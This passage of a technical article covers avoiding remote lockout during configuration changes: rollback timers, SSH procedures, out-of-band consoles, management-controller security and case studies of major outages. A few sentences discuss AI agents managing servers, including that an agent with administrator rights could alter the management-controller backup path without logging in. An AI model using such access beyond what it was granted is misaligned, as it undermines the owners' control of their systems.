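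NetworkManager, which runs the network on many other Linux systems, has a similar feature called a checkpoint. The operator puts her command after `nmcli device checkpoint`. According to NetworkManager's *nmcli* documentation, the program records the current settings, runs the command, asks for confirmation and restores the earlier settings if none arrives. It waits 15 seconds by default. In the example session in *Add "nmcli dev checkpoint"*, the proposal that introduced the command, the operator has to type the full word "Yes" rather than a single letter.

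Programs can use checkpoints directly. Haller, a NetworkManager developer, describes starting with a short timeout and extending it after each step, so that one checkpoint protects a whole series of changes. The countdown runs in the NetworkManager service, so it doesn't depend on the operator's session, whereas in `iptables-apply` it runs inside the script that the operator started from her terminal.

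Each of these tools restores only the settings it manages, so a NetworkManager checkpoint won't restore a firewall rule and `iptables-apply` won't restore an IP address.

### A home-made timer for everything else

The SSH server has no rollback timer of its own, but administrators can build one with `at`, a standard program that runs a command once at a set time. On Ubuntu, the steps look like this:

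1. Copy the working file with `cp /etc/ssh/sshd_config /etc/ssh/sshd_config.old`.
2. Type `at now + 5 minutes`, and enter the command that will copy the old file back and restart the SSH server.
3. Make the change and test it.
4. If it works, find the job's number with `atq` and delete the job with `atrm`.

A background service handles the job, so it runs even if the operator's session has ended. Like the scheduled reload on a router, it goes ahead unless she cancels it.

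The scheduled restore can fail in several ways. If she makes the copy after her first edit, the copy contains the mistake. If the job restores the file but doesn't restart the SSH server, the restored settings don't take effect. Many current systems also read extra SSH settings from a directory called `sshd_config.d`, and restoring the main file won't fix an error in those files. `at` may be missing or switched off on a small server, so she should run `atq` before the edit to check that the job is there.

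For a firewall, the job can load a saved set of rules or switch the firewall off. Switching it off leaves the server exposed until someone notices, but it is harder to get wrong.

A scheduled reboot, long used on Cisco equipment, is a poor substitute on a server. Rebooting a router discards the engineer's change because she hasn't saved it yet. On a server, she usually edits the file that the machine reads at startup, so a reboot loads the mistake again.

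### The full procedure for SSH

The usual way to change the SSH server's settings combines a saved copy, a syntax check and a second login:

1. Copy the configuration file, and schedule a job to restore it if nobody is near the machine.
2. Edit the file and run `sshd -t`, which reads the configuration and reports errors without applying it.
3. Keep the current session open and reload the server, with `systemctl reload ssh` on Ubuntu or `systemctl reload sshd` on Red Hat's systems.
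4. Log in from a second terminal over a new connection, with the account and key that will be in use from now on. Check that the account can still get administrator rights.
5. If the login works, cancel the job and close the first session. If it fails, go back to the first session, restore the copy and reload again.

The syntax check catches a misspelled option, which could otherwise stop the server from starting, but it doesn't detect a valid setting that differs from the one she wanted. For example, the option `AllowUsers` lists the accounts that may log in. If her account is `alice` and she types `AllowUsers alcie`, the file passes the check, the server reloads and her open session carries on, but her next login fails. Only the fourth step finds this error, or others such as turning off passwords before installing a key or picking a port that the firewall blocks.

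The administrator in the earlier example could have moved from port 22 to port 2222 more safely, because the server can listen on two ports at once. She could have listed both ports in the SSH configuration, allowed both through the firewall, and removed port 22 only after logging in successfully on 2222. At least one port she had already tested would then have been open at every stage.

The procedure is written for an operator who has two terminals and can leave one idle. An agent may instead run each command through a separate `ssh` call, which leaves no first session to keep open. Its next command tests a new connection, but if that connection fails, the agent has no session from which to restore the file. The scheduled job in the first step is then the only part of the procedure that can restore access. An agent that keeps one long session open has the opposite problem, because its later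 commands will succeed even when every new login would fail.

### When the rollback itself fails

Netplan's manual warns of known bugs in `netplan try` and tells users to "verify if the network configuration has in fact been reverted" after a timeout or a cancellation. The command is meant for administrators who might lose their connection, but an administrator who has lost it can't follow this advice. The manual adds that a reboot should fix any problem if the configuration on disk is in the expected state. If the administrator edited the file in place before running `netplan try`, the file may still contain the change being tested, and a reboot would then apply it.

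From the start, `netplan try` could not revert every setting. Launchpad's *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, the request to add the command to Ubuntu, said that it could not revert custom settings for bridges, which join separate network segments, or bonds, which combine several network ports into one link. The underlying service applies some of these settings only when it creates the device, so restoring the old values in the file may have no effect.

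Users soon reported other failures. In Launchpad's *netplan try*, a user tested a new address and a smaller packet size with a ten-second timeout. The screen showed "Reverting", but the device kept both settings and came back under a different name. In Launchpad's *additional ip is not removed after try/revert*, a rented server running Ubuntu 20.04 kept an address that the rollback should have removed, though a leftover address rarely locks anyone out. An update in 2021 stopped `netplan try` from working at all, according to Launchpad's *netplan try is broken*, and Ubuntu fixed that in every affected release.

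The most serious case is bug 2083029, Launchpad's *Try does not recover network*. A user whose server had two addresses removed one, ran `netplan try` over SSH and lost the connection. It should have come back after two minutes, and it didn't. The report traces the failure to two separate faults, one for each of the services that Netplan can use to run the network:

- systemd-networkd, the usual service on servers, reads its new settings files only if they belong to the right group of users. The rollback restored the old files with the wrong group, and systemd-networkd ignored them.
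- On Ubuntu 23.10 and later, restarting NetworkManager makes it rebuild its settings from Netplan's files. The rollback restarted NetworkManager while those files still contained the unconfirmed change, and so applied the change again.

In March 2025, before the report reached that diagnosis, Hershberger (2025) reproduced the failure and described it in a comment on *Try does not recover network*. Hershberger gave a machine a fixed address and let the time run out, but the address stayed. Hershberger noted that the developers had tried to avoid regenerating the settings during a rollback, and concluded that "it just doesn't work".

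The original request for the feature described it as fully covered by automated tests. The 2025 repair added tests that run `netplan try` on a working system. A rollback is easy to test badly because a program can restore every file correctly without reverting the live network settings.

Whether a server has the repair depends on its release. Debian's developers added it in April 2025, and Debian (2026) lists it among the changes in Netplan 1.2, packaged in January 2026. Ubuntu 24.04 received it on 16 July 2025 (Rosbrook, 2025, *netplan.io 1.1.2-2~ubuntu24.04.2 (Accepted)*), and Launchpad's *Change log for netplan.io package in Ubuntu* also shows it for 25.04. The log's newest entry for Ubuntu 22.04 is from October 2024, before the repair existed, although the bug was confirmed on Launchpad to affect that release. On a remotely managed 22.04 server, `netplan try` may therefore fail to bring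 the connection back.

While `netplan try` is running, a marker file stops other programs from regenerating the settings. If the file is still there afterwards, `netplan apply` fails until someone deletes it, though the error message identifies the file.

A rollback tool can also fail safely. Hasenack (2026), in *autopkgtest regressions with 3.14 as a supported version*, found that under a new version of Python, `netplan try` announced a 120-second wait but reversed the change immediately. This prevented operators from keeping new settings through the command but could not lock them out. Launchpad (2026) recorded a fix five days later.

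firewalld's time limits have failed in the dangerous direction, and silently. In Red Hat's *firewalld timeout options does not work with policy*, a user added a rule with a 15-second limit to a policy, which in firewalld is a set of rules for traffic passing between parts of the network. The command printed "success", but the rule was still there more than 11 minutes later. The user argued that if policies don't support time limits, the command should refuse. A second report, Red Hat's *Firewalld --timeout argument does not work for policies*, describes the same behaviour with a five-second limit. In both cases the rule admitted web traffic, so the failure left a service open for too long. An administrator who relied on the same option to lift a temporary block could have waited indefinitely.

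These bug reports show that rollback failed on particular versions, but not how often. Each failure is repeatable, so operators can test for it in advance. The test plan for bug 2083029 takes a few minutes. The operator changes a machine from an automatic address to a fixed one, runs `netplan try --timeout 3`, lets the time run out and checks with `ip a` that the automatic address has returned. A failed test leaves the machine with the wrong address, so the operator should use a spare machine running the same release, or one whose console they can reach.

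## Consoles and management networks that survive the change

When a rollback fails, as it did for the Netplan users whose servers kept the wrong address, the operator needs another way into the machine. Out-of-band access gives her one, as long as it doesn't depend on whatever she just broke.

### Ways back in

The oldest form of console access is the serial port, a socket on a router, switch or server that carries plain text to and from the device's command line. It has no network address, so a mistake in the device's routes or firewall rules can't block access to it. But it reaches only as far as its cable, so larger sites add a *console server*, a box with serial cables to many devices and a network connection.

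Many network devices also have a dedicated management port, a network socket that carries no user traffic. Cisco ranks in-band access first, for everyday work, followed by the management port and then the console.

Most business servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small computer on the main circuit board. HPE's version is called iLO and Dell's is called iDRAC. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), the controller has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has mains power and keeps running while the server is off. An operator who logs in to it can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, switch it off and on, and start it from a disk image they supply.

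Customers who rent a cloud server usually get a console in the browser instead. When one customer's firewall had closed port 22, a reply on the forum of the hosting company DigitalOcean recommended its Recovery Console, which works regardless of the server's network settings. But the server must be running and the customer needs a working root password, according to DigitalOcean's *How to Troubleshoot SSH Shell Environment Issues*. If the server gets stuck while booting, the console may show the error but no login prompt.

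A *rescue image* gets around that problem. It is a small operating system that starts in place of the server's own, so the operator can open the server's disk and fix an error in a file, such as a bad entry in the list of disks to mount at boot.

Someone on site can often help without any special equipment. pfSense firewalls have an "anti-lockout rule" that lets machines on the local network reach the administration page even if other rules would block them, so a remote administrator can talk an office worker through the repair. A person at the firewall's console can also reset a lost password from a menu. If the console is password-protected, the reset takes two reboots.

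| Form of access | Keeps working without | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Serial port and console server | The device's network settings | Power, a route to the console server, a login |
| Dedicated management port | The ports that carry user traffic | The device's own software, the management network, a login |
| Management controller | The server's operating system | Mains power, a route to the controller, a login |
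| Cellular link to the site | The site's wired connections | Power, mobile coverage, a paid-up contract |
| Cloud browser console | The server's network and firewall settings | The provider's website, a running server, a password |
| Rescue image | A system that boots | A readable disk and a way to start the image |
| Person on site | Any remote connection to the device | A way into the building, instructions, a login or a reset procedure |

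### The test of independence

The right-hand column matters most, because a backup path is only as good as the things it needs. Before a risky change, an operator can test the path on paper:

1. List everything the path needs, from her own desk to the device's login prompt.
2. Strike out whatever the change could break.
3. See whether the path still works with what is left. If it doesn't, remove the dependency or arrange another path before starting.

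Suppose an engineer is about to change the routing at the centre of a company's network, and her backup way in is a console server at the main site.

| What the backup path needs | Could the change break it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | No | None needed |
| A route to the console server | Yes, it crosses the same routers | A cellular link |
| Name resolution | Yes, the name servers are behind those routers | A written copy of the numerical address |
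| The login service | Yes, for the same reason | An emergency account on the console server |
| The badge system on the equipment room door | Yes, the readers check badges over the network | A metal key |
| A technician who can travel to the site | Only if the company's phones use the network | A private mobile number |

She had a nominally separate path, but the change could have broken most of it. If she were only adding a firewall rule to one server, she would strike out nothing, and the same console server would work well. Whether a path is independent therefore depends on the change, so she has to repeat the test for each kind of change.

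Cisco likewise recommends giving management routers and console servers two power supplies on separate feeds, ensuring that no two management circuits share a point of failure, and never sending management traffic through the devices it is meant to control. It also prefers login and logging services dedicated to the management network. The NSA describes sharing these services between networks as an often overlooked flaw, because an intruder can use them to cross from one network to the other. Shared login services are just as much of a problem for an engineer whose change has taken the login server down.

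In the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), agencies from several countries accept either a dedicated management network or a management VRF, which separates traffic only in software, using its own routing table on the same equipment. A VRF protects management access from a bad route in the users' table, but not from an engineer crashing the router or disabling a cable that carries both management and user traffic.

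Management controllers can have a similar hidden dependency. Moore explains that a controller may have its own network socket or share the server's, depending on the board and its settings. If they share one, an engineer who moves the switch port it connects to onto the wrong VLAN loses access to both. An administrator can also change which socket the controller uses with a command, so a network diagram showing two cables may be out of date.

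### How a shared dependency changes the odds

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an operator has two paths to a device, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

That is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose each path is still down 1% of the time, but a common cause, such as a login server they share, takes out both for 0.5% of the time. Each path must then fail for reasons of its own about 0.5025% of the time that the common cause is absent. The chance that both are down becomes

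0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025, or about 0.5%.

The operator would have no access for about 44 hours a year, 50 times as long, although neither path has become less reliable. Better equipment would barely help, because even if it eliminated every separate fault, the common cause would still produce nearly all of those 44 hours. Halving the time lost to the common cause would almost halve the total.

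An operator who has just locked herself out needs to know the chance that the backup is down *given that the main path is down*. That chance is 1% if the paths are independent and about 50% (0.5025 ÷ 1) with the common cause. It is close to 100% if her change broke something that both paths need, which is how some large operators have lost both paths in the same outage.

### Emergency credentials and drills

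An operator who reaches a working console still has to log in. If the usual login service is unreachable, she needs a *break-glass account*, an emergency account that the device can check by itself. Cisco recommends that devices fall back to a local account when they can't reach the multi-factor authentication service.

This kind of fallback weakens security, because an attacker who cuts off the login service then faces only a password. To limit this risk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners advise operators to use local accounts only in emergencies, verify that each use was authorised, and change the password afterwards. Their guidance, *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, also recommends keeping the everyday login server for network equipment separate from the main corporate identity system.

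The password also needs to pass the independence test. A password manager on the company network is no help when that network is down, so the operator needs a copy somewhere else, such as a sealed envelope in a safe. Guessing at a half-remembered password can make matters worse. After too many failed attempts, pfSense blocks the address they came from, and the administrator has to clear the block from the console or another address.

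Backup paths also stop working over time. Someone tidying a rack unplugs the serial cable, the contract for the cellular link lapses, or a colleague changes the emergency password and doesn't record it. Someone would notice within minutes if the everyday path broke, but nobody uses the backup until it is needed. A fault that appears at a random time between tests stays hidden for an average of six months if the tests are yearly, or three or four days if they are weekly.

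Cisco recommends testing console and management ports regularly, with scripts if possible, and failing over the management network at least once a year. An Australian government control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1610*, requires organisations to document a method of emergency access and test it when they introduce it and after each fundamental change to their infrastructure. This testing requirement is weak because none of the faults above involves a fundamental change.

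A script that checks only whether the console server answers won't detect a wrong password. A realistic drill starts outside the office, without the company's VPN or name servers. The operator connects over the backup path, logs in with the emergency account, runs a harmless command on the device and then changes the password.

If an AI agent administers the server, the server's owner has to decide whether to give the agent console access too. With it, the agent could repair its own lockout, but it could also break the backup path by the same kind of mistake. Leaving the console to a person avoids that risk, but the repair then has to wait until someone notices the lockout.

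An agent may be able to reach a management controller even without its password. Moore found that, on some makes, software with administrator rights on the server can manage the controller without logging in to it. An agent with those rights could therefore change the backup path from inside the server. TechSpot reports that Moore advises administrators to block this route.

A second Australian control, *ISM-1613* (ismcontrol.pages.dev), requires a central log of every use of a break-glass account. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applies its controls for identifying, authorising and monitoring users to both people and AI agents.

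### Cost and attack surface

A second path costs money. Cisco's full design has two routers, two switches and a console server at every site. Cisco suggests saving money by reusing retired production equipment that still has a support contract. The NSA's cheaper option separates the traffic in software but sends it over shared cables, which makes the second path less independent.

The more serious objection is that attackers can also use every extra way in, and a management controller is an especially valuable one. An attacker who takes it over can restart the server from a disk image of their choice. If they plant malicious code in the controller's storage, reinstalling the server's operating system won't remove it.

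The controllers' weaknesses are well documented. Many support IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. Under version 2.0, a controller will send a scrambled form of an account's password to someone who hasn't logged in, who can then try to work out the password offline. Researchers published this flaw in 2013, but any controller that follows the specification still has it.

Moore's 2026 scan of the public Internet found 83,659 management controllers. Of the 40,634 machines that answered IPMI requests, 24,129 (59%) gave out a scrambled password. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that a separate scan by the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers, of which 24,650 (about two thirds) did the same.

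Those operators had left their controllers open to the Internet, so they are probably more careless than most. For other operators, the more relevant figure is that nearly 29% of 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks had at least one critical vulnerability, according to TechSpot's report on Moore's work.

*CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one such flaw, which lets a remote attacker bypass the login on controllers running AMI's MegaRAC software. In June 2025, CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

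Console servers have security flaws too. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Armadin took control of an Opengear console server without a password and could then reach every device connected to it by serial cable. Opengear has released a fix.

Security agencies recommend isolating out-of-band access, logging its use and keeping it patched, rather than giving it up. In joint guidance with the NSA on management controllers, CISA (2023) noted that organisations often overlook credentials, firmware updates and network separation. CISA's *BOD 23-02* bars US federal civilian agencies from exposing these interfaces directly to the public Internet. The directive also covers serial ports that a console server connects to a network.

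The FBI and its partners also advise operators to admit only approved management machines, block outgoing connections from the management network except to login and monitoring systems, and send logs to a central server. For controllers that have no patch yet, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends restricting access to trusted addresses or a dedicated network. Operators can often turn off IPMI without losing access to the controller, since many controllers also offer a newer interface called Redfish and a console in the browser.

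This addresses the risk from the Internet well, but hardening can also remove a way back in. CISA's 2024 guidance for telecommunications companies tells them to allow management of network devices only from the out-of-band network. That removes the in-band path that Cisco treats as the everyday route, so the management network becomes the main path instead of the backup. An engineer who makes a mistake in its access rules can then lock herself out of everything it serves, unless the consoles have a separate route. Changes to the management network therefore need the same precautions as changes to any other, and it makes sense never to change it at the same time as the network it manages.

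### What a console can do that a timer cannot

A rollback timer restores only the settings it saved, and only if the mistake shows up before the operator confirms the change. A console has neither limit, so with a management controller or a rescue image, she can remove a bad boot entry the day after she made it, replace a damaged kernel, or delete the unconfirmed settings that `netplan try` left behind. She can also undo a mistake already saved to a router's startup configuration.

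Console repairs are slower, however, because someone has to notice the lockout, find the credentials and work out what went wrong. The total repair time also grows with each device affected. If a bad template locks an engineer out of 200 switches and each takes five minutes to repair by console, the repairs take nearly 17 hours. With a five-minute timer on each switch, all 200 would restore themselves at about the same time.

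The console and the timer protect against different failures, and an operator can use both for the same change. Before starting the timer, she logs in through the console, which proves that the path and the password work that day. She leaves that session open until she has confirmed the change.

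## What outage reports and surveys show

In several large outages, one fault cut off both the engineers' everyday access and their backup. The companies or outside investigators later published accounts of what went wrong.

### Changes that took the management network down

On 4 October 2021, Facebook cut off all its data centres during routine maintenance. Its backbone, a private network of fibre-optic cables, links them to each other and to the Internet. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down every connection on it. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

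A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's name servers translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. If they lose contact with the data centres, they stop announcing themselves to the Internet, because losing contact usually means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all stopped. They were still running, but nobody could reach them, and many of the tools Facebook's engineers used to investigate outages depended on them.

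The out-of-band network was down as well, and Facebook didn't explain why in its account. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security delayed them at the entrance. The routers inside were designed to be hard to modify, even with physical access. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes put the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook's engineers had never practised losing the backbone, but they had often practised losing a whole region, which helped them bring services back without further crashes.

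The Canadian operator Rogers took more than a day to recover from a similar lockout on 8 July 2022. Rogers carried its mobile, home and business traffic over one core network and was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers at 4:43 a.m. These routers sit between customers' connections and the core, and without the filter they passed on far more Internet routes than the core routers could hold in memory. The core began to fail within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

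The management network ran over the same core, so engineers lost that too. Rogers had no link from another provider to its operations centre. Its staff also relied on Rogers phones, so they had trouble reaching each other. They got to the operations centre after about two hours, and the company sent out SIM cards from competing operators after nearly five.

Above all, the lockout slowed the diagnosis. Engineers couldn't read the failed routers' error logs, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the crashed core routers instead of the distribution routers that had caused the crash. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers finished restoring service at 7:00 the next morning, 26 hours after the deletion.

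The reviewers found that limiting how many routes each core router would accept could have prevented the failure. Rogers has since added such limits, a physically separate management network, and links from other providers.

### Protections that disconnected the routers

The Australian operator Optus had a limit on routing information, and that limit caused an outage. At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, Optus began receiving changed routes from an international exchange run by its parent company, Singtel, which was upgrading software there. According to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the changes exceeded a preset safety level on about 90 routers, and each router disconnected itself from the core. Optus had many spare routers, but they all had the same setting and received the same routes. The chief executive told senators that her team had not known about this failsafe.

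Optus lost access to its own equipment even though none of its engineers had made a self-affecting change. According to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, the company couldn't reboot its routers remotely while its network was down, so staff went to 14 sites across the country and restarted about 100 devices. They began at 10:30 a.m., almost six and a half hours into the outage, and Optus declared it over at 4 p.m. A government review recommended requiring operators to keep remote access to their management tools during a core outage, and the Australian government agreed.

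The Rogers and Optus outages show that operators need to choose both a safe limit on the routes a router accepts and a safe response when that limit is exceeded. A router that ignores the excess routes may send some traffic the wrong way, but one that disconnects itself also cuts off the people who could correct the setting.

In August 2020, the American carrier CenturyLink disrupted its network with a single filtering rule. Routers exchange routes over Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) sessions. An extension called Flowspec lets an operator send firewall rules to many routers over these same sessions, usually to block an attack. In a notice reproduced in Qrator Labs' *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020), CenturyLink blamed a Flowspec announcement that interfered with BGP.

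ThousandEyes describes the result as an endless loop:

1. A router opens a BGP session and receives a list of rules.
2. It applies them in order until it reaches the bad one.
3. The bad rule blocks BGP, and the session ends.
4. The router loses the rules it learned over that session, reconnects and receives the same list again.

In effect, each router kept rolling back the bad rule and fetching it again. Cloudflare's *August 30th 2020* (2020) shows the disturbance from outside the affected network. BGP updates across the Internet rose from the usual 1.5 to 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26 megabytes during the outage.

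Recovery took about five hours. That afternoon, Ullrich (2020) reposted a status update in *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* that attributes the recovery to a configuration change made "at a high level". Sessions began to return after the change. Whether CenturyLink's engineers lost access is uncertain, but Tech Monitor quotes Cloudflare's suggestion that the rule and the flood of updates may have made it hard for them to log in to their own routers. Cloudflare also noted that several other large carriers disconnected from CenturyLink, apparently at CenturyLink's request.

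### Engineers shut out by their own login systems

In some more recent outages, engineers lost the tools and login systems they needed for repairs because these ran on the service that had failed. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, had two such outages in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications Cloudflare serves.

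Both outages began with a configuration change that reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed, and circular dependencies had taken down some internal systems. In November, customers without an open session or an access token also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings. The login page uses Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down.

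Cloudflare already released new software in stages and reversed it automatically if something looked wrong, but had not done this for configuration changes. In 2026 it reported that most internal configuration changes now follow the same process. It also found that only a handful of people had been able to use its emergency access, which covered few tools. It created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 engineers and other staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

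OpenAI had an outage of more than four hours on 11 December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new monitoring service overwhelmed the control plane of Kubernetes, the system that runs its programs across many machines. The control plane accepts administrators' commands. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — locked out of the control plane*, a training exercise based on OpenAI's account, explains that the overload also prevented engineers from applying the fix. Machines had saved recent name lookups and could run without the control plane for a while, so the damage stayed hidden until the new service was running everywhere.

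Heroku, which hosts customers' applications, had a longer outage on 10 June 2025 without anyone typing a command. Heroku (2025) traced it to an automatic operating-system update that should have been disabled. The update restarted the networking service on production machines. An old script set up each machine's routes only when the machine first booted, so the restart left the applications without outbound connections.

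Heroku's internal tools and public status page ran on the same infrastructure. Engineers took nearly six hours to notice the missing routes and almost two more to identify the update. They then needed an outside supplier to invalidate the token the updates used, which took until 19:18 UTC. Heroku declared the incident over at 05:50 the next morning, almost 24 hours after it began.

### Would a rollback timer have helped?

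A confirmed commit can restore a single router within minutes, but most of these faults spread far beyond the device where they began. The table gives a judgement for each case, assuming the operator's change had a rollback timer.

| Outage | What a timer could have done |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Possibly restored the backbone, if the command changed settings that the routers could reverse |
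| Rogers, 2022 | Restored the filter, though the crashed core routers might have needed a restart |
| Optus, 2023 | Nothing, because Optus had not made a change |
| CenturyLink, 2020 | Little, because the routers would have received the rule again |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Restored the old settings, if each server kept a copy and its own timer |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Removed the new service, if the timer did not depend on the overloaded control plane |
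| Heroku, 2025 | Nothing, because nobody knew that a change was under way |

Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on its core or distribution routers, and Xona Partners considered it "unclear" whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. If the engineer had used a ten-minute timer for the deletion at 4:43, she would probably have lost contact before confirming the change, since the core began to fail within two minutes. Rollback would then have restored the filter at 4:53 and stopped the flood, but a router that has run out of memory doesn't always recover when the load drops.

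Even then, the timer might have saved hours. The distribution routers would have reversed the last change automatically, and nobody would have had to work out which of the night's changes to undo. But the timer would not have reversed the change if she had confirmed it in the first minute, before the damage showed.

After the outage, Rogers introduced automated rollback for failed changes on its core routers. When the reviewers finished, Rogers was still investigating rollback for cases where engineers lose access to a router.

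The damage in the OpenAI outage appeared late, which makes such a fault harder to guard against. An engineer who tested the new service soon after installing it would have found everything working and confirmed the change. To catch the fault, her rollback timer would have had to run for longer than the DNS records stayed cached. A gradual rollout can also miss a fault if each stage is shorter than the time the fault takes to appear.

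Reversing a change also doesn't always repair the damage it has done. On 20 February 2026, a faulty change at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' Internet addresses, making them unreachable through its network. According to Cloudflare (2026), engineers stopped further withdrawals by reverting the change, but they still had to restore the blocks already withdrawn. Some customers restored their own through the dashboard, which they could still use.

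Operators can use a timer to limit how long a bad change stays on each device, and a gradual rollout to limit how many devices it affects at once. If Cloudflare had sent the November change to a small share of its servers first, engineers could have studied the failure with most of their own tools still working.

### Two spacecraft that lost contact with Earth

Spacecraft operators face the same problem but can't send anyone to the site. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, controllers sent it new battery-charging software that overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. Controllers tried for months to regain contact but never heard from it again. The lander had earlier been able to send data through two orbiters as well, but both had stopped operating by 1980.

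Voyager 2 survived a similar mistake. On 21 July 2023, when the spacecraft was almost 20 billion kilometres from Earth, a series of planned commands pointed its antenna two degrees away from the planet, and contact stopped. NASA had programmed the spacecraft to realign itself several times a year. The next realignment was due on 15 October, so controllers could expect to hear from it within 86 days even if they did nothing.

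They didn't have to wait that long, because a large dish near Canberra sent a powerful signal telling the spacecraft to turn its antenna back. The signal took about 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long. On 4 August, two weeks after the mistake, Voyager 2 was sending data normally.

The realignment can run all year without anyone starting or cancelling it, because realigning a correctly pointed antenna does little harm. With a scheduled reload on a router, an operator has to start the timer before a risky command and cancel it afterwards.

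The same schedule might not have saved Viking 1, because the new software had overwritten its pointing data with wrong values. Realigning would have helped only if the lander had used an intact copy.

### How reliable the accounts are

Large failures are more likely to be reported publicly. Millions of people noticed when Rogers and Optus went down, and both companies had to answer to regulators or politicians. An engineer who locks herself out of one office router and drives there to fix it probably tells only her colleagues. If a timer restores the old settings after five minutes, she may not tell anyone. Published accounts therefore can't show how often lockouts happen or how many rollback timers prevent.

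Some records of near misses exist, but they are confidential. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, has long run a system for members to share incidents under a nondisclosure agreement. Most of these incidents never became outages, and *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) leaves the near misses out of its figures. It rates the accuracy of public outage reports as poor and that of the confidential database as good or very good.

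Companies also have a stake in how their failures are presented, and their accounts change. Optus first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed during its outage, and two months later it raised the figure to at least 2,697. An Optus spokesperson reportedly blamed Singtel's exchange for the outage, and Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause. The next day, Optus called the upgrade the trigger and its own routers' settings the root cause. Cisco, which made the routers, said only that they had performed as configured.

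Other accounts leave out the details engineers most want. When Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about its faulty audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add to the company's blog post. The public version of the Rogers review has many redactions, including some in passages on the management network. Rogers had produced a thorough analysis of its April 2021 outage, but not of the later one under review.

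After the CenturyLink outage, Warren Kumari, the engineer with the egg timer, complained that the company's public explanation was incomplete and said he never expected to learn the full story. Jon Lewis replied that the company's own staff might not fully understand what had happened (Lewis, 2020, *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*).

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes earlier decisions look worse. Rogers initially rated its upgrade as high risk, but its rating system took account of earlier successes and had lowered the rating to low risk by the sixth phase. The reviewers called this an oversight. Surfing Complexity's *Verizon outage report predictions* points out that a report on another Optus outage, which began with a firewall upgrade, also criticised the risk rating.

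The criticism of Rogers is fair, since deleting a routing filter can do as much damage in the sixth phase as in the first. But two reports on failures can't show whether ratings are generally too low, because nobody investigates the low-risk ratings that turn out to be right.

### What the surveys suggest about written procedures

Surveys cover ordinary outages as well as famous ones. In February and March 2026, Uptime asked data-centre operators how human error had most often contributed to their IT outages over the previous three years. Donnellan and colleagues report that 59% of 199 respondents said staff had not followed procedures, the most common answer. Incorrect or unclear procedures were also a common answer.

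The 59% is a share of respondents, not of outages. Each respondent could choose up to three answers, and one with a single outage counted as much as one with ten. The answers are anonymous opinions, often about events from years earlier, and a manager may find it easier to blame staff than the procedure. The question covered everything that can interrupt a data centre's services, including power and cooling, so a technician throwing the wrong switch would count, and lockouts aren't reported separately.

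The sample is also small, and with 199 answers chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, even if Uptime had picked the respondents at random. FMLink's *Uptime’s 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks* reports a ten-point rise in this category between 2024 and 2025, but if those surveys had samples of similar size, chance could produce a change almost that large.

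A more basic problem is that the survey doesn't show how often staff ignore procedures without causing an outage. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and has ten outages, six of them after someone skipped the procedure. Whether skipping it made an outage more likely depends on how often staff also skipped it in the other 990 changes, as the invented numbers below show.

| | Staff skip the procedure 100 times | Staff skip the procedure 600 times |
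|---|---|---|
| Outage rate when they skip it | 6 in 100, or 6% | 6 in 600, or 1% |
| Outage rate when they follow it | 4 in 900, or 0.4% | 4 in 400, or 1% |
| What this suggests | Following it cuts the risk by more than 90% | Following it makes no difference |

A survey of outages alone would report the same 60% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, Uptime would need to know how staff handled the changes that went well.

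Even so, the result is evidence against relying on written procedures alone. The respondents' organisations had procedures, and the most common complaint was that people hadn't followed them. The answers to another 2026 question also support this. Of 220 respondents, 92% thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and they split almost evenly between calling its contribution minor, moderate or major.

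At Rogers, staff could have followed every step of the procedure and still caused the outage. The system had rated the change as low risk, so they didn't have to test it in a laboratory or get approval from more senior colleagues.

Written lessons from other companies' failures don't always help either. According to the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Heroku's outage had almost the same cause as the worst outage at the monitoring company Datadog, which happened two years earlier. Both involved the same version of Ubuntu, the same system program and a restart that cleared the network routes.

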